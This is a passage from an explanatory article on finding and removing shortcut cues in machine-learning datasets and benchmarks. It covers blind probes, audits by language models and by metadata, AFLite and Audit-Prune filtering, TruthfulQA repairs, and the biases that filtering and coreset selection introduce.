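The large gains are on VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, whose designers generated questions from templates. Some CV-Bench questions ask which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that involve them, while bookcases are never the closer object in the 42 questions that involve them. A model can learn this pattern from four folds and use it to answer questions in the fifth without using the images.

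By contrast, the stress test found little to learn in MMMU, a benchmark that requires a lot of specialist knowledge. Yet GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without their images. GPT-4o had no training on the other folds, so Brown and colleagues attribute most of its success to knowledge from its original training. For example, someone who knows typical appliance sizes can answer "How tall is the refrigerator?" without a photograph, even if no other question in the test is about refrigerators. In a family of models with language components of different sizes, blind scores on MMMU rose with size, which fits this explanation, while those on VSI-Bench stayed flat.

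The two problems need different fixes. Evening out the distribution of answers would remove much of what the probe learned from VSI-Bench, but it wouldn't stop a model from using background knowledge to answer MMMU questions without the picture. Preventing that would require questions whose answers depend on the picture.

The 52.3% also can't be compared directly with the MMMU figures in the table, because it is the share of questions answered correctly, while the table averages the probability of the correct option. Measured by accuracy, Qwen2-7B did gain 5.4 points on MMMU from the fine-tuning. It gained about as much on MMStar, a benchmark whose designers selected questions that need the image, so MMMU may contain a few learnable patterns after all.

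MMStar also shows why an ordinary blind test is not enough. Without fine-tuning, the model scored 24.2 on MMStar and 25.5 on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench. Both scores were close to guessing, so a designer who ran only the blind test would have thought the two equally safe from shortcuts. After fine-tuning, the model gained 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on the VSI-Bench questions.

The procedure trains on the test set because most of these benchmarks come with no training data, and because separate data from the same source would reveal only the biases of the process that generated the questions. Such data could miss a pattern that arose when someone selected or filtered the test set. The whole procedure takes about 36 minutes on one high-end graphics processor for the 5,130 questions of VSI-Bench.

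Fine-tuning a language model doesn't show which cue the model used. For benchmarks built from templates, Brown and colleagues therefore also use a random forest (a large set of decision trees) as a probe. It works from hand-written features and trains in seconds. On VSI-Bench's questions about object size, the average size of that type of object accounted for almost 97% of the forest's measured feature importance. Designers could drop objects such as dishwashers, which are all about the same size, or find more varied ones. The per-question scores can also help designers choose which questions to delete.

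Partial-input probes miss cues that lie in the withheld part of the input or in how the parts relate. The stress test omits the video, so it can't detect a caption or type of background that correlates with an answer. A hypothesis-only model can't detect word overlap between the hypothesis and the premise, because it isn't given the premise. A stronger probe with the same text might also find more, so Brown and colleagues treat their score as a lower bound.

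### Patterns proposed by a language model

Finding and naming cues that relate two parts of an input requires patterns beyond single words. An earlier automatic method started from a trained model instead of the data. In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2021) collected the words to which a sentiment classifier gave the most attention weight. They then compared datasets, reasoning that "good" matters in every kind of review while "Spielberg" matters only in film reviews. Finally, they replaced each remaining word with near-synonyms. The classifier's prediction for one kitchen-product review changed from negative to positive when "bread" was replaced with "loaf", which suggests that "bread" was a shortcut.

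For film reviews, human judges accepted none of the top ten words as shortcuts after the first step, one after the second and four after the third. For restaurant reviews, the counts were one, four and six. Each step helped, but even the final lists contained many mistakes. The comparison between datasets also misses any cue that every dataset shares, which can easily happen if they were all written under similar instructions.

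Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, have a language model propose the patterns. They tested the method on MultiNLI, using 5,000 sentence pairs with the three labels in equal numbers. It has four steps:

1. GPT-4o receives small batches of pairs without their labels and suggests surface patterns that shouldn't matter for the task. It writes each one as a line of code that is either true or false for any pair, such as "the hypothesis contains 'never', 'no' or 'not'".
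2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the code matches its description, and GPT-4o repairs it where necessary. A program then merges near-duplicates.
3. The program runs every pattern on all the pairs and looks for associations with a label. It tests them on 70% of the data, with a correction for the number of tests, and keeps only those that recur in the other 30%.
4. For each surviving pattern, the method checks whether a trained classifier actually uses it.

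The patterns are code, so the program can apply each one to the whole dataset at no further cost and get the same result every time. On MultiNLI, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns. Repairing and merging them left 172, and the statistical step selected the ten with the best combined score for strength, frequency and precision.

Step four first tests the classifier on sentence pairs that contain the pattern but have a different correct label from the one associated with it. If the classifier wrongly chooses the associated label more often on these pairs than on pairs without the pattern, the pattern is then tested with counterfactual edits. GPT-4o rewrites a sentence pair to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label the same. The program accepts the edit only if code confirms that the pattern is gone and Qwen3-32B, without being told the old label, gives the new pair the same one. A pattern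 counts as used if, across the accepted edits, the classifier's probability for the associated label falls by more than three percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

Ravuru and Srivastava tested two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa. BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six, with the same result in all three training runs. These are five of the ten:

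| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Edits tested | Average fall in BERT's probability | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | entailment | 3.5 | 106 | 15.0 points | both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | neutral | 3.3 | 93 | 11.1 points | both |
| Negation in hypothesis | contradiction | 2.9 | 421 | 7.9 points | both |
| Words like "all" or "never" in both sentences, negative in only one | contradiction | 8.1 | 47 | 10.1 points | BERT only |
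| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | contradiction | 10.0 | 27 | 7.4 points | neither |

(An odds ratio of 3 means that the odds of the label are three times as high when the pattern is present as when it is absent.)

A cue's strength in the data was therefore a poor guide to whether a model used it. Simple word overlap had one of the lower odds ratios but the largest effect. This is plausible because overlap occurs in 88.5% of the entailment pairs, while the last pattern occurs in only 1% of the contradictions, so a model gains little by learning it.

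However, the conclusion that BERT doesn't use the last pattern is less certain than it looks. Removing the pattern lowered BERT's probability by 7.4 points, almost as much as removing negation did, but the test had only 27 edits, compared with 421 for negation. Ravuru and Srivastava calculate that a test this small had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. They still think BERT probably doesn't use the pattern.

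The sentiment results were more surprising, because BERT used none of the tested patterns by the method's criterion. The statistical step had selected ten patterns from each of two collections of film reviews, with average odds ratios of about 5. Almost all were lists of words such as "excellent" and "terrible". Five patterns in one collection and eight in the other appeared in enough reviews to test. Removing these lowered BERT's probability for the associated label by well under one percentage point on average.

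Ravuru and Srivastava expected the null result, because reviews express positive opinions through words of praise. The result is therefore consistent with "amazing" being genuine evidence of sentiment. It also shows that the language model is unreliable at identifying spurious patterns, since it was told to propose only patterns that the task doesn't need. The edit test corrected that mistake, at least on the one training run they tried.

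The null result shows that BERT doesn't depend on those particular word lists, but not that it understands reviews. An edited review must still express the same opinion, so it has to convey praise without the listed words. A classifier that only adds up approving phrases would also give nearly the same answer before and after such an edit, and BERT may be doing the same.

The patterns were useful for training models on inference. HANS is a test made of sentence pairs with high word overlap, many of which are not entailments. "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge" share every word, but neither follows from the other. BERT scored 52.4% on HANS after ordinary training. Ravuru and Srivastava trained it alongside a small model that received only the patterns, so that learning them would help BERT less. They also gave more weight to pairs where the patterns were misleading.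 BERT's score rose to 65.0%, while its accuracy on MultiNLI fell by no more than 1.2 points. RoBERTa, which started at 74.5%, gained about four points.

HANS measures reliance on overlap, so the gain shows that the method can rediscover a shortcut researchers had known about since at least 2019. A second dataset, CivilComments, is a better test of discovery. It contains online comments marked as toxic or not, and human annotators recorded whether each one mentions any of eight identity groups. Comments that mention some groups are more often toxic, so a classifier may learn to treat the mention itself as toxic. Without using the group annotations, the method found patterns covering six of the eight groups and missed "male" and "female". The ten single words most strongly associated with toxicity were all insults and covered none of the groups.

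One full search of MultiNLI, including the edits, cost about $9.54 in language model fees. That is cheap enough to repeat, but the search can find only patterns that a language model proposes and a line of code can express. Ravuru and Srivastava list topic, writing style and other hidden properties as cues that their method misses. In one part of a benchmark for reward models, none of 95 candidate patterns passed the statistical step. They note that this could mean either that the data has no surface cues or that its cues can't be expressed in such code.

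Editing a sentence to remove one pattern usually changes something else too, and when a pair contains several patterns, GPT-4o's edits target them all at once. The measured fall is therefore an upper bound on each pattern's individual contribution.

### Comparing labels with recorded attributes

Some cues are hard to find in text or pixels but easy to find in metadata. For example, a hospital may have recorded which machine took each image, even if no one can tell by looking at the image. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, an audit developed at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration to find such cues. It measures two things for every recorded attribute.

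Utility is how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the label. In information theory this is the mutual information between attribute A and label Y,

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and H(Y | A) is what remains once the attribute is known. The audit adjusts the result for chance, and calculating it needs only the spreadsheet.

Detectability is how well a model can predict the attribute from the input. A classifier usually receives the image but not the spreadsheet, so an attribute that leaves no trace in the image can't be a shortcut, however well it predicts the label. To measure detectability, the researchers train a model to predict the attribute, test it on held-out items, and calculate the mutual information between its predictions and the true values.

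If malignant skin lesions are more common in older patients, a model could guess age partly by recognising malignancy, and age would seem detectable even if nothing else in the image revealed it. When the condition causes the appearance of the image, the researchers therefore train separate models on the malignant and the benign images to predict attributes such as age. They don't do this when the measurements come before the outcome, as in predicting deaths from hospital readings, because looking only at patients who died can create a false association. For instance, a patient who died without injuries is more likely to have had a serious illness.

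They applied the audit to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 images of skin lesions, with the labels reduced to malignant and benign:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

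The attributes with the highest risk are the image's original height and width, which have nothing to do with the patient. A model could still predict them after the researchers resized every image to the same dimensions before the audit. They probably reveal which camera or clinic produced the image. Skin colour shows why both measures are needed, because a model can partly detect it, but it carries almost no information about malignancy in this dataset.

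Drenkow and colleagues translated a utility of only 0.05 into a possible loss of performance. They stamped an easily visible mark on the images, controlled how often it agreed with the label, and trained a classifier on the result. They then tested the classifier twice, once with the mark as in training and once with the mark always indicating the wrong label. For a mark with about the same utility as year or image size, the AUC fell by about 0.2 between the two tests. This is a worst case, since real attributes are harder to detect than a stamp and their relationship with the label rarely reverses completely.

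They also audited 5,201 passages from medical records that experts had marked for stigmatising language about patients. In two of the three tasks, the clinical specialty predicted the label better than the patient's race or sex did. A model that relied on specialty could still treat groups differently, because all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients in these records were female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. In a third dataset, of 34,386 intensive-care records, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as when no temperature was recorded.

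*Data AUDIT* (2023), which introduced an earlier version of the audit for medical images, tested it on cues known to be present by inserting artificial marks with different degrees of association with the label. Across hundreds of trained models, the method reliably identified marks that were nearly imperceptible. But the researchers knew about the marks and could give the audit a record of which images had them.

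An audit of real data depends on which attributes people recorded. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* gives an example from August 2026 of a dataset that combines images from a cancer clinic and a general dermatology clinic. The cancer clinic often puts a ruler beside a lesion to track its growth, so a model can learn to associate rulers with cancer. ISIC's recorded attributes do not include rulers. If rulers are more common in images of a certain size, the audit might flag size, but someone would have to look at the images to find the ruler.

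Drenkow and colleagues write that their audit would automatically find cues like hospital watermarks and chest drains, which earlier researchers discovered by hand. It can find them only if the dataset has a column for them. Experts must then judge the results, since a genuine symptom would also score highly on both measures.

Removing every attribute that an audit flags may change little, as one fake-news corpus shows. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) examined a widely used collection of 21,417 real and 23,481 fake news articles. Classifiers routinely achieve F1 scores above 0.98 on it. F1 combines the share of articles classified as fake that really are fake with the share of fake articles that are classified as fake, and its maximum is 1.

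Verma found three leaks:

- The subject field gives the answer away completely. Real articles have the subjects "politicsNews" and "worldnews", while fake ones have six others, so a classifier with only this field scores 1.000.
- The real articles all come from the Reuters news agency, and 99.2% of them contain its name, compared with 0.04% of the fake ones.
- The corpus contains 6,251 duplicates. After an ordinary random split, 19.4% of the test articles also appear word for word in the training data.

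Fixing all three reduced the F1 of a simple word-based classifier only from 0.9935 to 0.9814. Verma then deleted the 1,000 words with the greatest weight in the classifier, and it still scored 0.926. When trained on just 543 articles, it scored 0.933. The remaining cue is the publishers' general style, which is spread over thousands of words, so deleting a short list of words can't remove it. Comparing sources can't isolate the style either, because every real article has the same source.

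Verma could still test how well the style carried over to new topics by training on some subjects and testing on others. The classifier's F1 fell from 0.9905 to 0.8067, but much of the fall came from a different balance of real and fake articles in the test set. With the balance matched, F1 was 0.9427. Average precision, which measures ranking quality without depending on a cutoff, fell by 5.2 points. For DistilBERT, a small neural language model, it fell by 12.9 points, even though DistilBERT had been almost perfect on the ordinary split. Its greater capacity had made it better at using the shortcut. Splitting the articles by date showed almost no loss, so an auditor who tried only that split would have missed the shortcut.

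The hardest test used LIAR, a separate collection of short political claims rated by fact-checkers. All three models that Verma trained on the news corpus ranked these claims little better than chance, with AUCs between 0.54 and 0.57, and none was more accurate than always choosing the more common label. Some of that failure may come from switching from full articles to single claims, since one sentence gives a model trained on long texts little information to use.

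## Removing shortcuts by deleting, reweighting or adding items

Deleting items from a dataset changes no wording, but it can still create a new cue. Suppose a dataset has 100 true answers and 100 false ones, and that each answer is either negated or not, and either long or short:

| | Long | Short | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, negated | 32 | 48 | 80 |
| True, not negated | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| False, negated | 10 | 10 | 20 |
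| False, not negated | 40 | 40 | 80 |

Guessing that every negated answer is true and every other answer is false gets 160 of the 200 right, or 80%. Length doesn't help, because 50 of the true answers and 50 of the false ones are long.

To remove the negation shortcut, a program keeps 20 answers from each row, with long and short ones in the same proportions as before. Negation now predicts truth only 50% of the time. But 26 of the 40 remaining true answers are long (8 with a negation and 18 without), compared with 20 of the 40 false ones. Guessing that long answers are true and short ones are false is now right for 46 of the 80 answers (26 true and 20 false), or 57.5%.

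The reason is that 90% of the true answers without a negation are long, compared with 40% of the negated ones. Negated answers were four times as common in the original data, so 50% of all true answers were long. With equal numbers of each, 65% are long. Length is an artefact of the cleaning, since it predicted nothing beforehand. A result of 57.5% could easily be luck in a set of 80 answers, but not in a set of 20,000 with the same proportions. Deleting the same number of answers at random would leave length at 50% on average.

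Reweighting has the same problem. Giving four times the weight to true answers without a negation and to false answers with one keeps all 200 answers in the dataset. But the weighted mix is the same as the mix after deletion, so length again predicts truth with 57.5% accuracy.

Adding items can avoid the artefact. Writers could add 60 true answers without a negation and 60 false answers with one. If half of each batch were long, the negation and length cues would both end up at 50%. But if the writers matched the lengths of the existing answers of each kind, length would again reach 57.5%, so they would have to know that length mattered.

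A more thorough program could also balance length, by keeping 2 long and 18 short negated true answers instead of 8 and 12. Each cue alone would then be right 50% of the time. But a rule that combines them, calling an answer true if it is negated or long but not both, would be right 70% of the time, up from 58% in the original data. Balancing every combination would leave 16 of the 200 answers, because only two true answers are both short and not negated.

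### Deleting the items that a simple model finds easy

Real datasets have far more than two cues, and nobody can list them all. AFLite, the filter that Namjoo and colleagues ran on TruthfulQA for comparison, needs no list. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, analysed it and tested it on several large datasets. It works as follows:

1. Train a model on a small random sample of the data, a tenth in the case of SNLI, and set that sample aside. Use the model to turn each remaining item into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it.
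2. Split the remaining items at random into two parts. Train a simple linear classifier on the embeddings in one part and have it predict the labels in the other. Repeat this with many different splits.
3. Give each item a predictability score, which is the share of these predictions that were correct. If the classifiers predicted an item 64 times and were right 60 times, its score is 0.94.
4. Delete the items with the highest scores, up to a fixed number per round, as long as their scores reach a set threshold.
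5. Return to step 2 with the items that are left. Stop when too few items reach the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to a chosen minimum size.

A classifier never predicts an item it trained on, so a high score means that a pattern learned from other items predicts its label. The repetition matters because each deletion changes which of the remaining items are predictable. When Le Bras and colleagues deleted the same number of SNLI items in a single pass with a single model, RoBERTa's accuracy fell to 72.1%, compared with 62.6% under the full procedure.

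| Accuracy on SNLI | Full data (550,000 training items) | Random subset (92,000) | AFLite subset (92,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa, given only the second sentence | 72.0% | 70.4% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% |

The random subset shows that having less training data explains little of the fall. The partial-input probe's accuracy dropped by more than 20 points, so the filter did weaken the shortcut in the second sentence. But if the three labels were still about equally common, the probe's 48.5% is well above chance, so some of that shortcut remained.

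People's accuracy also fell, by about ten points. AFLite deletes easy items regardless of why they are easy, and Le Bras and colleagues accept that it may have removed some that were easy for good reasons. Such a filter may also keep a disproportionate number of items with ambiguous or wrong labels, because these are hard to predict. Le Bras and colleagues suggest that future filters take human accuracy into account.

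The filtered items were more useful for training than the same number chosen at random. Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on a more lightly filtered version of SNLI with 182,000 items and tested it on HANS, a test of high-overlap sentence pairs. On one kind of HANS pair, the model scored 94.1%, compared with 88.4% after training on the full dataset and 56.6% after training on a random subset of equal size. It also beat the full-dataset model on the other two kinds, by about 17 and 18 points. But they used only the HANS pairs that are not entailments, so a model that had become less likely to answer "entailment" would also have improved. On the pairs in another test that require world knowledge, training on the random subset gave slightly better results than training on the filtered one.

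Deleting training images can make a network less accurate, even when a filter selects which ones to delete. A network trained on all of ImageNet scored 20.6% on ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs. It scored 10.4% when trained on only the 40% of ImageNet that AFLite kept, and 8.5% when trained on a random 40%.

Dataset cartography (Swayamdipta et al., 2020) ranks items by how a model's predictions for them change during training. Namjoo and colleagues point out that it therefore needs a training run, while their own filter can work on a finished test set.

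### Stronger models and stronger filters

AFLite's results depend on the model that produces the embeddings. When Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI with embeddings from an older and weaker model, RoBERTa still scored 78.9% on the remaining examples. A dataset filtered using current models may therefore be easier for later ones.

Schwartz and Stanovsky describe the result as an arms race. They collected scores for six language datasets whose builders had filtered out items that a model could solve easily. In each case they compare the first published baseline with a later, larger model:

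| Dataset | First baseline | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| SWAG | 59% | 86% |
| ReCoRD | 47% | 94% |
| DROP | 47 F1 | 88 F1 |
| HellaSWAG | 47% | 93% |
| αNLI | 69% | 92% |
| WinoGrande | 79% | 90% |

Models essentially solved each dataset within a year or two, often scoring higher than people. Researchers then collected new datasets and filtered them more aggressively. Schwartz and Stanovsky conclude that larger models found subtler shortcuts.

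The scores alone don't show that the later models improved by using shortcuts. Those models were also trained on much more text, so some of the improvement may come from better reading or more knowledge of the world. Separating these explanations would require testing each model on new items without the suspected shortcuts.

For SWAG and HellaSWAG, a program generated wrong answers and replaced any that a model could easily reject. Le Bras and colleagues warn that a model may then learn to tell machine-written text from human-written text, which would be an artefact of the cleaning. AFLite avoids this risk because it only deletes items and adds no machine-written text.

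### How TruthfulQA lost 314 questions

TruthfulQA has needed repair twice. Its original multiple-choice version offered one true answer and four or five false ones, many of which were paraphrases of each other. Because only one option is correct, a test-taker can rule out any two that mean the same thing. For example, one question asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is really about, and its options include both smoking weed and smoking marijuana.

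TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, calculated that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% on this version without seeing the questions. The tree eliminates options that imply other options and looks for the odd one out. A language model applying these two rules got about two-thirds of the answers right.

In response, Lin, Chua and Evans released the current two-answer version and checked whether models had been exploiting the old format. Nearly every model scored higher with two options than with five or six, so the researchers concluded that the extra options had not helped the models and that earlier results were probably valid. This is weak evidence, because guessing is right half the time with two options but at most a fifth of the time with five or six. A model that partly exploited the paraphrases could still have scored higher on the new version.

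Chandak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small language model to choose between the new version's answers without seeing the question, and according to Namjoo and colleagues it was still right 83% of the time. Part of that success probably comes from knowledge, since a model can often recognise a false statement without seeing the question. The six-feature probe has no such knowledge, so its score of 68.9% comes entirely from wording.

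Namjoo and colleagues built a filter called Audit-Prune, published in September 2026, to remove the pairs that most help this probe. It gives each pair i the score

b(i) = Σ |w(f)| × |d(i, f)|.

Here d(i, f) is the difference between the true and false answers in feature f, measured in standard deviations, and w(f) is the probe's weight on that feature. The sum includes only features where the pair differs in the same direction as the dataset as a whole.

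Suppose the probe weights the number of negations at 0.8 and length at 0.1, and true answers generally have more negations and more words than false ones. If one pair's true answer is 1.5 standard deviations higher on negations than its false answer but shorter, negation adds 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 to the pair's score and length adds nothing. If a pair's false answer has more negations, negation adds nothing to the score, so the filter tends to keep such pairs, and they offset the shortcut.

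Audit-Prune deletes the pair with the highest score, retrains the probe and scores every pair again. It repeats these steps until the probe's AUC is at or below a chosen target. It then goes back through the deleted pairs and restores any that would not push the AUC above the target.

With a target of 0.53, the filter kept 476 of the 790 pairs, including 89 that it had deleted and then restored. The AUC fell from 0.715 to 0.528, barely distinguishable from guessing. Rescoring was essential, because when Namjoo and colleagues scored the pairs once and deleted them in that fixed order, the AUC never fell below 0.583.

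A stricter target removes more questions. The filter would have kept 598 pairs at a target of 0.60 and 401 at 0.51. The scoring rule also affects how many pairs remain. A variant that also used the probe's confidence kept 67 more pairs at a target of 0.55, but 90 fewer at 0.53. Audit-Prune makes the best available deletion at each step, which doesn't guarantee the largest possible clean subset.

AFLite left an AUC of 0.603 at the same size, but the comparison favours Audit-Prune, which minimises the measure used to judge it. AFLite removes pairs that are predictable from their embeddings for any reason, including those the six features don't cover. Namjoo and colleagues say the result should not be surprising.

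The smaller test still ranked models in roughly the same order. Across 14 openly available models, the rank correlation between scores on the 476 pairs and on all 790 was 0.915, where 1 means identical order. Random subsets of 476 pairs averaged 0.961, and 8% of them had a lower correlation than the cleaned set. The cleaning may have changed the order slightly, but chance could also explain the difference.

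### Do classifiers trained on the cleaned pairs learn better?

Namjoo and colleagues next used TruthfulQA as training data. They built nine classifiers on the embeddings of existing language models and trained each one separately on all 790 pairs, on 476 random pairs and on the 476 cleaned pairs. They tested the classifiers on the two sets of 131 questions described earlier. In the flipped set, the false answers have the negations, hedges and extra length. The natural set contains ordinary factual questions.

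Five of the nine improved significantly on the flipped set:

| Source of the embeddings | Flipped set: all pairs | Flipped set: random 476 | Flipped set: cleaned 476 | Natural set: all pairs | Natural set: cleaned 476 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7% | 24.2% | 45.0% | 63.4% | 61.1% |
| BGE-large | 34.4% | 34.7% | 45.8% | 64.9% | 60.3% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 42.7% | 40.4% | 63.4% | 64.1% | 61.8% |
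| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5% | 33.2% | 58.0% | 61.1% | 67.2% |
| ModernBERT-base | 61.8% | 45.6% | 73.3% | 53.4% | 48.1% |

Deleting pairs at random produced no such gains, so the improvement came from which pairs were deleted. But two of the five still scored below 50% after cleaning, meaning they chose the false answer more often than the true one. They were probably still relying on the negations and hedges, or on something correlated with them.

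The probe got every flipped pair wrong even when trained on the cleaned data. The test measures only which answer in a pair scores higher, and the flipped answers differ sharply in the misleading direction, so a very small leftover weight on each cue would be enough to produce this result.

On the natural set, seven of the nine classifiers scored slightly lower after training on the cleaned pairs than after training on all the pairs. None of these differences was statistically significant, and having 314 fewer training pairs could explain them.

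The flipped questions are an extreme test, because few people write falsehoods in the required style. The instructions to the language model that wrote them include a sample beginning "Nothing rivals carrots for sharper night vision". The gains show that the classifiers depend less on these cues, but are a poor guide to how much accuracy would improve on ordinary text.

Namjoo and colleagues list other limits. Their word lists for negation and hedging are in English, and they designed their features with TruthfulQA in mind. More features could catch more shortcuts, but the filter might then overfit, lowering the score on this data without removing the underlying pattern.

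The cleaned set has too few questions on some topics to support conclusions about them. Besides losing questions about superstitions and myths, it keeps only 1 of 10 questions about politics, 2 of 10 about education and 3 of 16 about nutrition.

### Automatic and hand-written filters on VSI-Bench

A person who understands a dataset may choose better deletions than a program. Brown and colleagues compared the two on VSI-Bench, their main example of a benchmark that models can partly answer without its videos.

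Their automatic filter follows AFLite's loop but uses a random forest that never receives the video. The filter deletes the questions that the forest answers best, then retrains the forest on the rest. The hand-written filters use a different rule for each type of question. For example, they delete a question about an object's size if the size is close to the average for that kind of object.

Brown and colleagues judged each filter by the vision-blind gap, which is a model's score with the video minus its score without it. A wider gap means that more of the score depends on seeing. These are the gaps for a video model that had trained on similar questions:

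| How they chose the deletions | Share deleted | Vision-blind gap |
|---|---|---|
| No deletions | 0% | 12.4 |
| At random | 54% | 12.2 to 12.4 |
| Automatically, within each question type | 54% | 14.1 to 14.7 |
| With hand-written filters | 54% | 16.7 |

The automatic filter widened the gap by about two points and the hand-written one by more than four. Random deletion had almost no effect, so the gains came from which questions were deleted. The automatic filter also had to rank each question type separately to widen the gap. When it ranked all multiple-choice questions together and all numerical questions together, and deleted 19.5% of the benchmark, the gap stayed at 12.4.

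The hand-written filters lowered the model's score without video from 44.7 to 32.0. Its score with video also fell, from 57.1 to 48.7, because the deleted questions had been easy for it with or without video. Of seven models tested, the gap between the two scores widened substantially only for the two models that had scored highest without video. For one of the others, it narrowed by half a point.

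The hand-written filters also skewed the mix of skills that a model's average score reflects, because they deleted 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues therefore released the pruned benchmark as a separate test instead of a replacement. They warn that pruning can create new patterns in the answers, and they did not repeat their Test-set Stress-Test on the pruned questions.

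Two reasonable probes can also select different items to delete. In one comparison, a language model selected 200 questions and the random forest selected 1,000, but only 68 appeared on both lists, compared with about 39 expected by chance. Replacing the language model with another of similar size changed about 40% of its top 1,000 questions. Brown and colleagues conclude that there is no single correct pruned set.

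As a control, they deleted 100 questions from MMMU, where their stress test had found few learnable patterns. The gap rose from 6.7 to 7.5, well within the range of 4.6 to 8.8 that random deletions produced. If a filter does no better than random deletion, the dataset may have few of the shortcuts that the filter can detect. However, the model was poorly suited to this test, since its gap also barely changed on the pruned VSI-Bench.

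### Filters that skew what they leave behind

Filtering data for reasons unrelated to shortcuts can also strengthen associations in the same way. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes a case from 2022, in which the company used classifiers to remove violent and sexual images from the hundreds of millions of captioned pictures used to train DALL·E 2, an image generator.

OpenAI tested the filter by training two earlier image generators, one on the original data and one on the filtered data. Given the prompt "a ceo", the first produced more men than women, while the second produced almost only men. The filter had cut the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% and that of "man" by 6%.

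OpenAI suggested two causes. The original images may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often, and the classifiers themselves may have been biased. OpenAI had also set the filter to miss as little as possible. The filter removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images did not break the content policy.

The fix was to reweight the images that remained after filtering. OpenAI gives the example of a dataset with equal numbers of cats and dogs. If a filter removes half of the cats and three-quarters of the dogs, cats make up two-thirds of what is left. Counting each remaining dog twice makes the two groups equal again.

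Nobody has to choose the categories by hand. OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the original or the filtered dataset, with both equally likely beforehand. Each image in the filtered dataset then gets the weight

P(original | image) / P(filtered | image).

If the classifier gives an image a probability of 0.8 of coming from the original dataset, the image gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. OpenAI used a weak classifier to pick up broad categories that the filter had made less common, because a strong one might learn exactly what the filter removes.

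After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" in the captions were within 1% of their original values. The reweighting used only the images, so the captions were a reasonably independent check, though only for the keywords that OpenAI chose to count. Weights also can't restore a kind of image that the filter has removed completely, and they don't correct bias in the original data. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*, OpenAI made the filters less selective for DALL·E 3, which enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against generating women.

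Engineers also delete data simply to save computing time. They try to find a coreset, a small part of the training data that produces nearly as good a model as the whole. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, tested how this affects known shortcuts in ten datasets. They measured the strength of a shortcut with the ratio

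P(a | y) / P(a),

which compares how common a cue a is within class y with how common it is overall. A value of 1 means no association, and a dataset's bias level is its highest value for any cue and class.

One way to choose a coreset is to train a model on all the data and rank items by how far its predicted probabilities are from the correct labels, counting those with large errors as hard. On one dataset of car photographs, keeping a random tenth of the items gave a bias level of 1.92, compared with 1.54 for the hardest tenth and 2.0 for the easiest. This makes sense because a model that relies on a shortcut makes its largest errors where the shortcut suggests the wrong label. Choosing items instead by their distance from typical examples in an embedding left the bias level almost unchanged.

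A lower bias level did not always produce a better model. These are worst-group accuracies after training on 40% of the data:

| Dataset | Random items | Hardest items | Easiest items | Equal numbers from each group, as far as possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.2% | 74.6% | 30.2% | 83.3% |
| MetaShift | 73.8% | 78.5% | 58.6% | 78.5% |
| MultiNLI | 60.5% | 46.0% | 46.0% | 57.6% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 58.9% | 38.3% | 79.0% | 71.1% |

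Keeping the hardest items helped on Waterbirds and MetaShift but did serious harm on MultiNLI and CelebA. Even balancing the groups, which requires labels for the shortcut, was slightly worse than random selection on MultiNLI.

The quality of the items matters as well as their balance. Dharmasiri and colleagues built very small coresets with the same number of items from each group, but varied which items they chose. Choosing the hardest items in each group gave lower worst-group accuracy than choosing at random, even though the bias level was the same. Hard items include mislabelled and very unusual ones, from which a model learns little. Leaving out the hardest 3% improved several of the smallest coresets.

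Mulchandani and Kim report in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning* (ICLR 2025) that a network learns a shortcut mainly from a small number of the items that contain it. Their method deletes only those items, and nobody has to name the shortcut or mark where it appears. This would keep far more data than AFLite, whose strict form removed more than four-fifths of SNLI. But the proof by Lin, Tan and colleagues about shape and colour still applies, so the method will fail on data where its assumptions about shortcuts are wrong.

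Any filter has to run before training. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) tested two ways to remove a rare shortcut from networks that had already learned it. The first deleted the examples containing the shortcut and continued training on the rest for 70 more passes, as many as in the original training. The second estimated the deleted examples' influence and subtracted it from the network. On all three datasets, the networks relied on the shortcut about as much as before. Someone who finds a shortcut after training will therefore probably need to clean the data and train a new model.

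### Adding items

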